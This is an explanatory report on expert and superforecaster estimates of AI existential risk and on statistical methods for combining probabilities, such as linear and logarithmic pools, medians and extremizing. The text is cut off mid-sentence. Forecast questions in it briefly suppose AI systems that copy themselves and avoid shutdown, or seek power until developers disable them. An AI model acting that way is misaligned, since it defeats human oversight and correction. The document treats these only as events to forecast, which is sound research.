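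Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation. They think it likelier that participants looked for confirmation of what they already believed than that they followed the rules of probability, which would have required them to treat a well-informed opponent's opinion as evidence and move towards it. They also think participants did this more freely when no outcome would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it surpasses people would also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100.

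### A longer argument between fewer people

If the problem was too little engagement, more time on a single topic should have helped. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this in April and May 2023. Their paper, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They chose eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people worried about AI. The worried participants had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the Effective Altruism community. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

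Their main question was about existential catastrophe, which included both extinction and a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. The table shows their medians next to XPT's.

| Median probability by 2100 | XPT, start | XPT, end | Collaboration, start | Collaboration, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More worried group | 6% | 3% | 25% | 20% |
| Less worried group | 0.5% | 0.38% | 0.1% | 0.12% |
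| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Ratio of the two groups' odds | 12.7 | 8.1 | 333 | 208 |

The starting gap was so wide because the researchers had picked people who disagreed, so it isn't representative of experts or superforecasters in general. It is more informative that the gap hardly closed, even though each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts during the debate, three gave a reason from outside the debate, which was the new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

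Misunderstanding therefore seems a poor explanation, and so does disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the worried group gave 88%. The groups differed about what would follow. The worried group's median forecast was that AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%.

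Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement between the sceptics and the worried group to their starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Eight weeks of discussion did little to change either starting point, and it is hard to think of a fact that would change them.

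### Questions that would change minds

The collaboration also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change what people believe about the risk. In one example, a worried participant gives a 25% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance that some reassuring event will happen by 2030. If the event happens, they will lower their forecast of catastrophe to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, they will raise it to 29.7%. A consistent person's forecast today equals the average, weighted by probability, of the forecasts they might hold later, and here 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

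Such a question is valuable to the extent that its answer should improve the forecast. This participant expects a logarithmic score of 0.562 without the answer and 0.533 with it (lower is better). Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would bring the score to 0, so the question is about 5% as valuable as that knowledge. By the researchers' own measure, at least half of the participants in each group had a question worth 5–10%.

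One of the best cruxes for both sides was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought this about 1% likely but would raise their risk forecast from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The worried group would relax somewhat if it didn't. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Large expected reductions are rare for a logical reason. If both sides agree on how likely an event is, its answer cannot be expected to narrow the gap at all, because each side's average later forecast equals its present one. (A journal version appeared as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).)

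McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, searched for cruxes more systematically. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and asked each for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100. Each event could lead to further questions, which form the branches of the conditional tree. The researchers turned the events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how each answer would change their minds. For comparison, the superforecasters rated ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

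| Question | Source | Value, as a share of knowing whether extinction happens |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people in a country of money, votes or free movement | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| AI developers have to disable a system that seeks power | Interviews | 1.59% |
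| Success in aligning superhuman AI | Platforms | 0.28% |
| AI passes a version of the Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, whose users pick questions that interest them in their own right. The ratings also came from only eight people, all fairly sceptical about AI risk. The experts put more value on questions about whether researchers had aligned AI, while the superforecasters preferred evidence of actual harm. A government could still use the method to decide which events to watch for. But even the best question, which was about whether a great many people had died, left these forecasters with nearly 94% of their uncertainty.

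### Reciprocal scoring

None of this rewards anyone for a careful forecast about 2100. Reciprocal scoring is meant to do so. Each forecaster predicts the median answer of another group without seeing that group's answers, and earns more the closer the prediction is. The organisers can pay as soon as both groups have finished. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes such methods as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, for judging forecasts, explanations and policy options.

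The reasoning depends on whom people have to predict. In Karger's example, someone predicting a random New Yorker's opinion on a complicated subject may do best to answer 50%, whatever the evidence shows. But if the other group is well informed and careful, the best way to predict its median may be to work out the right answer and assume that the group will do the same.

An experiment with 1,500 members of the public supports this method for short-term questions. A third of them gave forecasts without pay, a third earned money for accuracy against real events, and a third earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group. Rewarding people for predicting superforecasters' answers can therefore motivate them as well as rewarding them for predicting real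 events. But superforecasters are known to answer the kind of questions used in the experiment well. Nobody has such a record on human extinction, and people find it hard even to tell very small probabilities apart.

Reciprocal scoring rewards conformity when the other group may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster has found a good reason to put a risk at 8% rather than the usual 3%, and expects a quarter of the other group to have found it too. The other group's median will stay near 3%, so the forecaster will score best by answering 3%. Scoring against a median gives forecasters no reward for using knowledge that only a minority holds. If two groups predict each other, both can also settle on a widely published number simply because each expects the other to know it.

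XPT limited this danger by also asking for people's own forecasts, and its report relies mainly on those. Karger and colleagues used the predictions about other people's forecasts separately, and found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about the long run. This error does not show that they misjudged the risk itself.

### LEAP's question about rapid progress

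LEAP's 23% for rapid progress by 2030 also came from asking experts to predict other people's answers, but its first report presented the figure as a probability. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, by the Effective Altruism Forum contributor titotal, describes the error and credits Yarrow with finding it.

Suppose someone believes there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. They think "rapid" has a 90% chance of being the panel's most common choice in 2030 if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The probability that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.361, or 36%. This is higher than 23% because the panel could be wrong in either direction, but progress is much more likely not to be rapid, so wrongly picking "rapid" is the more likely mistake. Even if the panel has only a 10% chance of being wrong in each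 case, the probability is 28%.

LEAP asked a different question, which was what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid". Suppose the same person expects 60% of them to choose it if progress is rapid, and 15% on average if it isn't. The expected share is 0.23 × 60 + 0.77 × 15, or about 25%.

| What the question asks for | This person's answer |
|---|---|
| Probability that progress will be rapid | 23% |
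| Probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice | 36% |
| Percentage of panelists who will choose "rapid" | 25% |

A footnote in LEAP's report added to the confusion by describing the result as the probability that "rapid" would be the most common choice. The best answer to the question LEAP did ask also depends on the scoring rule. In titotal's example, it is 35% of the panel under squared error, which LEAP uses, and 20% under absolute error. Few respondents are likely to have worked this out. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what it asked for. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, later wrote that he had misread it.

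The Institute defended asking for forecasts of the panel's votes because those forecasts can be scored. A plain forecast of rapid progress could never be scored, since panelists in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. Karger added that the question separates a panelist's own views from the panel's, so even someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can usefully predict what colleagues will say. He also disputed that the error was important, because the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence.

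The Institute has good reason to ask about the panel, since it needs answers it can score, but it could ask the direct question too. titotal points out that a person who answers 50% may think rapid progress has a 50% chance and trust the panel completely, or may think that the panelists will answer at random. The proposed remedy is to ask people for their own probability as well as a prediction that the Institute can score. If LEAP had also asked how far respondents trusted the panel, an analyst could have calculated their own probabilities from their answers. In the first example, (0.361 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) gives the original 23%.

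The Institute's correction fixed three passages in the report, but it doesn't let us tell which question each respondent had in mind. The economic survey has a milder version of the same problem because its wording refers to the panel's most common choice. An economist who thinks rapid progress is impossible, but thinks there is a 10% chance the panel will see it anyway, would have answered 10%, the same as the median economist in that survey.

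## Combining probabilities of a single event

Experts who answer the same question usually give different probabilities, even after weeks of argument. An analyst who needs one figure normally takes the arithmetic mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds. The choice matters most for small probabilities, which are common in forecasts of AI catastrophe.

The arithmetic mean, or linear pool, adds the probabilities and divides by the number of experts:

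mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

To find the median, the analyst puts the probabilities in order and takes the middle one, or the point halfway between the middle two if the panel has an even number of members. The geometric mean of odds, or logarithmic pool, starts from each expert's odds, oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ). The analyst multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and turns the result back into a probability:

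pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

Averaging the experts' log-odds gives the same answer. All three methods can give some experts more weight than others, but here everyone counts equally.

Suppose five experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The corresponding odds are 1/99, 1/49, 1/19, 1/9 and 1. The fifth root of their product is 0.0655, which corresponds to a probability of 6.1%. The table also shows how the combined probability changes if one expert changes their answer.

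| Panel | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 13.6% | 5% | 6.1% |
| Lowest answer falls to 0.01% | 13.4% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Highest answer rises to 90% | 21.6% | 5% | 9.2% |

The median stays the same whether the highest answer rises or the lowest answer falls. The arithmetic mean rises by eight percentage points when the highest answer goes up, but it hardly moves when the lowest falls from 1% to 0.01%. The geometric mean of odds responds to both changes, because a hundredfold cut is a large step in log-odds, from −4.6 to −9.2.

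The difference is even clearer with two experts. If they give probabilities of 1% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the arithmetic mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to about 1.0%. At 0.01%, the arithmetic mean is 5.005% and the geometric mean of odds is about 0.33%. With two experts, the median equals the arithmetic mean. A forecast of exactly 0% would make the geometric mean of odds zero whatever the other expert said, so an analyst has to deal with zeros before using this method.

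The choice of averaging method seldom matters much when forecasts are less extreme. In simulated panels of ten whose answers mostly lay between 10% and 90%, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds usually differed by no more than 3 percentage points. When the answers ranged from 0.7% to 99.2%, the difference could reach 18 points.

### What each pool preserves

Statisticians have often compared pooling methods by checking whether the result depends on things that shouldn't matter, such as how finely a survey divides the possible outcomes. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) gives the example of two weather forecasters, one who puts the chances of sun, cloud and rain at 60%, 36% and 4%, and another who puts them at 75%, 5% and 20%. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the two forecasts for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which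 gives 75%, 15% and 10%.

If the analyst had merged cloud and rain into "not sunny", the same forecasters would have given sun 60% and 75%, and the geometric mean of odds would have been 68%. So with geometric pooling, the chance of sun depends on whether the survey treats cloud and rain as one outcome or two, while the arithmetic mean is 67.5% either way. In a survey on AI, "no catastrophe" might likewise get one pooled probability in a yes-or-no question and another in a list that separates extinction from permanent disempowerment.

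With the arithmetic mean, nobody can change the pooled probability of one outcome by adding or removing others. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, count this stability as a practical argument for the arithmetic mean. But it also has a drawback, which *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) illustrates with a joke. A Mr X asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and also asks each for the probability that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one of them thinks this likely, Mr X should stop trusting that professor about New Jersey too. A pool that uses only the answers about Nixon's home ignores this information.

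Another test of a pooling method is whether it gives the same result when the evidence is applied before pooling as when it is applied after. Suppose two experts assign a catastrophe probabilities of 1% and 10%, then learn of a finding that they agree is nine times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. They each multiply their odds by nine, which raises their probabilities to 8.3% and 50%. The arithmetic mean of these is 29.2%, but averaging the original probabilities to get 5.5% and then applying the evidence gives 34.4%. The geometric mean of odds gives 23.2% in either order, because multiplying every expert's odds by nine also multiplies the pooled odds by nine.

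Statisticians call a pool with this property externally Bayesian. Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only one that has it. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) later described all externally Bayesian pools in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, and Dietrich and List explain that some of these use weights that depend on the experts' opinions. For a yes-or-no question, the median of an odd-numbered panel is also externally Bayesian, since evidence that everyone interprets in the same way can't change the order of the experts' probabilities.

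Dietrich and List value the property because, without it, someone holding evidence could influence the result by choosing when to release it. In the example, waiting until the analyst had averaged would add five percentage points. But *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) points out that the arithmetic mean lacks the property only if the experts' weights stay the same after the evidence arrives. The expert who said 10% considered the finding more likely in advance than the expert who said 1% did, by a ratio of five to three, so its publication is a reason to trust the first expert more. If the analyst changes the weights from 50% each to 62.5% and 37.5%, the mean of the updated answers is 0.625 × 50% + 0.375 × 8.3%, or 34.4%, the same as averaging first.

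Taking the arithmetic mean of experts' probabilities can make two events look dependent even when every expert treats them as independent. Suppose one expert gives each of two unrelated events an 80% chance and another gives each a 20% chance. They then put the chance that both events happen at 64% and 4%, respectively. The arithmetic mean is 50% for each event and 34% for both together, but two independent events with a 50% chance each would both happen only 25% of the time. The logarithmic pool, applied to the four possible combinations of outcomes, gives 25%, as independence requires.

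*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) proves that the logarithmic pool preserves independence in this sense, but Dietrich and List report that no linear or geometric pool preserves it for every pair of events unless the pool copies one expert. These results are compatible because an event in a more detailed survey may consist of several merged outcomes, and the logarithmic pool doesn't handle merging consistently. Losing independence isn't always a mistake. If the first event happens, an analyst who was unsure which expert to trust should put more trust in the one who gave it 80%, and so should think the second event more likely as well.

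Dietrich and List give a theorem, due to earlier mathematicians, that rules out a formula with all of these advantages. Suppose the pooled probability of each event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event, and the pool adopts the experts' opinions when they are all the same. If there are more than two possible outcomes, the pool must then be linear. It must also give each expert the same weight on every outcome, because otherwise the pooled probabilities may not add up to 100%.

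A linear pool with fixed weights can give different results depending on whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) states that no formula can be consistent both when outcomes are merged and when new evidence arrives. Strictly speaking, the one exception is to follow a single expert and ignore the rest. Genest also found that two appealing requirements together led to this kind of single-expert pool, and called the result generally unacceptable.

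The two properties don't conflict for a single yes-or-no question, because it has only two outcomes and there is nothing to merge. An analyst who cares about one such question can use the geometric mean of odds and keep both properties. The properties do conflict when a survey asks about several related outcomes.

Some statisticians doubt that these tests should decide anything. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* reports the objection of Genest and Zidek, who reviewed the subject in *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986), that a pooled probability is not any one person's belief, so there is no reason to expect it to behave like one. The statistician Dennis Lindley shared this objection. It is fair when the number only describes a group's opinion. But a government that intends to update the number as news comes in will be using it as its own belief,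 and will want it to behave like one. Dietrich and List make a similar distinction. They think linear pooling can be justified as a fair way to represent a group's opinions, but not as the best way to use its evidence.

### Medians that contradict one another

Surveys of AI experts usually report a median for each question, and these medians can be impossible to combine. Suppose AGI must arrive before 2040, between 2040 and 2070, or later if at all. Three invented experts each favour a different period:

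| | Before 2040 | 2040–2070 | After 2070 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Expert B | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Expert C | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Arithmetic mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Each expert's answers add up to 100%, but the medians add up to only 30%. Someone who read only the medians would conclude that the panel considers every possibility unlikely, although one of the three has to happen. By the theorem in Dietrich and List, any method that pools each question separately and respects unanimity can guarantee consistent results only if it is linear, and the median isn't. The analyst could rescale the medians to 33.3% each, but the figure for one period would then depend on the answers about the others.

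Multiplying medians is just as risky. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by then at 2%, 20% and 40%, respectively. Each expert's probability of AGI followed by catastrophe is the product of their two answers, which gives 1.8%, 10% and 4%, with a median of 4%. Multiplying the two medians, 50% and 20%, gives 10%, two and a half times as much. The figure of roughly 16% for LEAP's smaller harm event by 2031 could have the same error, because it is the product of 62% and one in four.

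The arithmetic mean solves the first problem but not the second. In this example, the average answers to the two questions are 50% and 20.7%, and their product is 10.3%, but the average of the experts' own products is 5.3%. The two results differ because the expert who considers AGI most likely also considers it least dangerous. Analysts should therefore multiply each expert's answers together before pooling across experts, which they can do only if the survey's organizers publish individual answers.

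Sometimes an expert's own answers are also inconsistent with each other. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* notes that linear pooling usually carries such inconsistencies into the result, while geometric pooling always produces consistent probabilities. The rescaling step ensures this, but it doesn't identify which of the expert's answers was wrong.

### Rival models and considered judgements

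When the probabilities come from models that can't both be right, only the arithmetic mean is correct. LEAP's probability of a catastrophe is 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose, for simplicity, that these are the only possible speeds and are equally likely. Out of 1,000 such futures, 10 of the 500 slow ones and 50 of the 500 rapid ones would have a catastrophe. The total is 60 in 1,000, or 6%, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds would incorrectly give 4.5%.

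The weights in such a calculation are the probabilities that each model applies. If slow progress were three times as likely as rapid progress, the answer would be 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10%, or 4%. An analyst who believes that one expert on a panel has the right probability, but has no idea which one, can justify using the arithmetic mean by the same reasoning.

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds accept this, but their claim is about all-things-considered judgements, in which each expert has already weighed the rival models and colleagues' arguments. On this view, an expert's answer is a summary of evidence rather than a model that may or may not apply, and log-odds are the natural unit for evidence. Under Bayes' rule, a finding that is ten times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not raises a person's log-odds by 2.3, wherever they started. As Neyman explains, if experts share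 a starting point, someone who starts there and receives evidence of average strength would end up at the average of the experts' log-odds.

Neyman illustrates the advantage of logarithmic pooling with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and seen nothing, so she gives that bed a probability of 0.04% and divides the rest equally between the other two. Another expert has looked under the second bed and does the same. Together they know that the monster is almost certainly under the third bed. The arithmetic mean gives the third bed only 49.98%, but the logarithmic pool gives it about 95%. A pooling method should give substantial weight to a very low probability when it reflects this kind of evidence.

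The theory behind this is less settled than the example suggests. Neyman asks why we should average the experts' evidence rather than add it up, which is the starting point for extremizing. Dietrich and List think geometric pooling suits experts who share all their information and differ only in how they interpret it. For experts with separate private information, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities instead. However, *Support for Geometric Pooling* finds that when people start from the same beliefs and then receive information privately, geometric pooling can, under certain assumptions, give the same result as full Bayesian updating on everyone's announced beliefs. So the case for geometric pooling depends on assumptions about what the experts know and how it overlaps, and calling a forecast "all things considered" doesn't settle whether those assumptions hold.

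A card game shows that no average can be right for every panel. A dealer shuffles a jack, a queen and a king and gives one card each to A, B and C, and the highest card wins. A looks at their own card and says that C has a 50% chance of winning, so A doesn't have the king. B, who hasn't heard A's answer, also says 50%, so B doesn't have it either. C must therefore have the king and is certain to win, but the arithmetic mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 50%. The correct answer depends on how each expert arrived at 50%, which can't be inferred from the number alone.

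Forecasts of AI catastrophe have features of both rival models and considered judgements. In the adversarial collaboration by Rosenberg and colleagues, the two sides' final answers were about as considered as anyone's, but the sides still held rival starting assumptions, much like two models of which at most one can be right. The arithmetic mean of their final medians, 0.12% and 20%, is 10.1%, and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%. A rule that prescribes one pooling method for rival models and another for considered judgements therefore doesn't settle which figure to use.

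### Results on questions that have resolved

The best-known comparison supports the geometric mean of odds. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had better Brier scores than either the arithmetic mean or the median, and an extremized version did best. In 1978, David Seaver compared pooling methods using eleven groups of four people and 100 trivia questions, and found little difference. But his participants' answers lay between 5% and 95%, where the methods give similar results.

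Metaculus provides a much larger set of questions. The table gives average scores on 847 of its resolved yes-or-no questions, first with all forecasters counting equally and then with more weight on recent forecasts. The last two columns also give recent forecasts more weight, but cover only the 330 questions from a later period. Lower scores are better.

| Pool | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights | Brier, recent weighted more | Log, recent weighted more | Brier, later questions | Log, later questions |
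|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.090 | 0.290 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.091 | 0.294 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.094 | 0.310 |

The geometric mean of odds scores best in every column, but only by a small margin. When recent forecasts are weighted more heavily, its logarithmic score is 0.022 better than the arithmetic mean's, so it typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 2% higher, such as 71.5% instead of 70%. Weighting recent forecasts more heavily improved the arithmetic mean's Brier score by 0.016, twice as much as switching to the geometric mean of odds did with equal weights.

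Part of this advantage may come from the forecasters' excess caution. The geometric mean of odds is usually further from 50% than the arithmetic mean, so it has an advantage whenever a crowd is too cautious, as Metaculus users clearly were before 2020. If this were the whole explanation, the advantage should have largely disappeared once they became better calibrated. On the later questions it was smaller by the Brier score but almost unchanged by the logarithmic score, so excess caution probably explains only some of it.

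On the 847 Metaculus questions, the geometric mean of the probabilities did slightly better than the geometric mean of odds, but for the wrong reason. Metaculus users tended to overestimate how often the answer would be yes, and this method lowers the pooled probability of yes. In a later rerun of the test, it no longer did better. The method is also inconsistent, because pooling 1% and 10% gives a 3.2% chance that an event will happen and a 94.4% chance that it won't, which don't add up to 100%.

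The scoring rule doesn't explain the results either. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) pairs the Brier score with the arithmetic mean and the logarithmic score with the geometric mean of odds. Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%. Compared with copying one of them at random, the arithmetic mean, 30%, improves the expected Brier score by 0.04 whether or not the event happens, and no other answer guarantees as much. The geometric mean of odds, 25%, gives the best guaranteed improvement in the logarithmic score, 0.11. These guarantees cover the worst case and don't determine which mean scores better on average. On Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds scored better on both rules.

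Neither Metaculus nor the geopolitical tournament could test forecasts of AI catastrophe, which is a more serious limitation here than the small margins. The Metaculus analysis counted forecasts in whole percentages from 1% to 99%, so it can't show whether a pool should treat 0.1% differently from 0.01%. Its forecasters could also see the site's current median while answering. The results support the geometric mean of odds as a default for ordinary questions with experienced forecasters, but give little guidance on how far a single expert's tiny probability should lower the pooled probability of extinction.

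### A prize of 500 or a sure 10

The main objection to the geometric mean of odds concerns decisions. Suppose a government can choose between a certain benefit worth 10 and a project worth 500 if it works and nothing if it fails. One expert gives the project a 10% chance of working and another gives it 0.1%. With the arithmetic mean of 5.05%, the project's expected value is 500 × 0.0505, or about 25, and the government should choose the project. With the geometric mean of odds, which gives about 1.04%, the expected value is 5.2, and the government should take the certain benefit.

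If each expert is equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean gives the correct decision. The project is worth 50 if the first expert is right and 0.5 if the second is, for an average of 25.25. The geometric mean of odds does even worse if the second expert says 0.0000001%. Even a prize of 500,000 would then have an expected value of only about 5, so the government would turn the project down although an expert it had no reason to distrust gave the project a 10% chance.

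Defenders of the geometric mean reply that such experts can't be equally credible, because a careful forecaster wouldn't give a probability of 0.0000001% without overwhelming evidence. If one person gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads and another gives it almost none, the second has probably seen how it landed. Between two well-calibrated experts, the extreme answer should therefore count for more. This argument is persuasive for forecasters with long track records, but specialists often calculate a tiny probability from a model and report it without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. For a catastrophe with no precedent, nobody can check whether a tiny probability came from a well-calibrated forecaster or from a specialist who ignored that chance.

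They also reply that a probability should be the best estimate of the truth, however it will be used. A cautious government can put more value on avoiding the loss without changing the probability. This is sound, but it doesn't show that the geometric mean of odds is the best estimate, and it may not be if one expert on the panel could be badly wrong.

The arithmetic mean is also wrong for some decisions. Suppose two experts put the chance that an institution will fail in any given year at 10% and 0.1%, and a planner needs to know how long it will last. If the first expert is right, it will last 10 years on average, and if the second is right, 1,000 years. A planner who trusts both equally should expect 505 years. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities implies 20 years and the geometric mean of odds implies 96, which is closer but still far off. Neither method accounts for what the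 planner will learn over time. If the institution survives its first ten years, the planner should trust the second expert almost three times as much as the first, and the chance of failure in the following year falls from 5.05% to 2.7%.

It is therefore safer to calculate the value of each option under each expert's forecast, then average those values, weighted by how much the government trusts each expert. For a simple bet like the project, this gives the same answer as a linear pool with those weights. It also makes the disagreement easier to judge. The project is worth more than 10 if the first expert has more than about a 19% chance of being right. Using the geometric mean of odds amounts to giving that expert a 9.5% chance of being right, and if the second expert's answer drops to 0.0000001%, the implied chance falls to about 1 in 9,500. If the second expert's answer alone wouldn't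 reduce the government's trust in the first expert that much, the government shouldn't use the geometric mean of odds for this decision.

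## Shared evidence and extremizing

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every chance of heads from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and each then gives the probability that the next flip will be heads. Seeing one head makes a bias of 80% twice as likely as a bias of 40%, so each possible bias b gets a weight proportional to b. The average bias with these weights is

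∫ b² db / ∫ b db = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

Both experts therefore say 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the panel has seen one head, and 2/3 is the right combined answer. If they watched different flips, the panel has seen two heads. The weights are then b², and the right answer is (1/4) / (1/3), or 3/4. The arithmetic mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 2/3 in both cases.

A probability of 2/3 means odds of 2, and 3/4 means odds of 3. The analyst gets from the first to the second by multiplying the log-odds by ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.58. Statisticians call this adjustment extremizing, because it moves the pooled probability further from the experts' starting point, here 50%, and they call the multiplier the extremizing factor. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, use the same coin to explain why extremizing can help. Each expert has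 seen only part of the evidence, so if the parts point the same way, someone who had seen all of it would have moved further than the average expert.

The extremizing factor can be larger for larger panels. If ten experts each see a different flip land heads, the right odds are 11 to 1 and the factor is ln 11 / ln 2, or 3.46. The factor is still 1 if all ten see the same flip.

The factor also depends on what the evidence is about. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, describe a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is the two-headed one. Each sees a head and says 2/3, as before. But if they saw different flips, the right answer is now 4/5, or odds of 4, which gives a factor of exactly 2. An analyst who knows only that two experts said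 2/3 can't tell whether the right answer is 2/3, 3/4 or 4/5.

### The formula, with and without a prior

If ℓᵢ is the log-odds of expert i and d is the extremizing factor, then

pooled log-odds = d × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n

A factor of 1 gives the ordinary geometric mean of odds. A factor of n multiplies all the experts' odds together, which counts every expert's evidence in full.

This version always moves the pool away from 50%, so it misleads when the experts started somewhere else. If their starting probability, or prior, has log-odds ℓ₀, the formula becomes

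pooled log-odds = ℓ₀ + d × (average log-odds − ℓ₀)

Neyman gives the example of a disease that 0.1% of people have, and a test that is ten times as likely to be positive in people who have it as in people who don't. One positive result raises the probability from 0.1% to about 1%. Suppose two doctors have each seen a positive result from a different test of this kind, and both say 1%. If the tests' errors are independent, the two results raise the odds a hundredfold, so the right answer is about 9%. The second formula gives this answer with a factor of 2. The first formula, with the same factor, gives 0.01%, as if two positive tests were evidence that the patient is healthy.

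Even the 9% is too high if one test tends to give a false positive when the other does. If the tests always make the same errors, the second result adds no information and the probability is still 1%.

### How overlap determines the factor

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar turn this idea into a model called the partial information framework. They imagine all the information about an event as a pool of tiny pieces, some favourable and some unfavourable. The event happens if the favourable pieces outweigh the unfavourable ones, which has a 50% chance before anyone sees any of the pieces. Each forecaster sees the total of only some of the pieces and gives the event's correct probability given that total. Forecasters disagree in this model only because they have used different information.

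In the simplest case, every forecaster uses the same share δ of the pool, and any two of them have a fraction λ of their information in common. The extremizing factor for n forecasters is then

d = γ × √((1 − δ) / (1 − γδ)), where γ = n / (1 + (n − 1)λ)

This factor multiplies the average of the forecasts' probits, which are positions on a normal bell curve and behave much like log-odds. The table shows the formula's results for two forecasters who each use 30% of the pool and both give a probability of 2/3.

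| Information the two forecasters share | Factor | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.65 | 87% |
| Half | 1.44 | 73% |
| All | 1.00 | 67% |

The extremizing factor rises with the number of forecasters and with how much each one knows, and it falls as more of their information overlaps. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) extends the framework to forecasts of quantities, and its results also suggest that extremizing helps most when forecasters have little information in common.

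When nothing is known about the overlap, Satopää and colleagues estimate δ and λ from the forecasts themselves. Better-informed forecasters should give answers further from 50%, and forecasters with the same information should give similar answers. Satopää and colleagues therefore treat wide disagreement as a sign that the forecasters have different information.

### A factor for when the overlap is unknown

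Neyman and Roughgarden look for a factor that does reasonably well however the experts' information overlaps. In their set-up, an analyst chooses a method, and an opponent then chooses the pattern of information that makes the method perform worst. If the opponent can choose any pattern, no method can guarantee anything. For example, suppose two experts each receive a random digit, 0 or 1, and an event happens if the digits differ. Both experts say 50% because each knows only one digit, although the two digits together determine the answer.

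Their main assumption, which they call projective substitutes, rules out such cases. It requires that when everyone learns one more expert's evidence, any group of experts can predict any other group's belief at least as well as before. Roughly, each new piece of evidence must be worth less the more the experts already know. The analyst must also know the prior, and each expert must honestly report the expected value calculated from that prior and their own evidence.

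Under these assumptions, the recommended factor for k experts is

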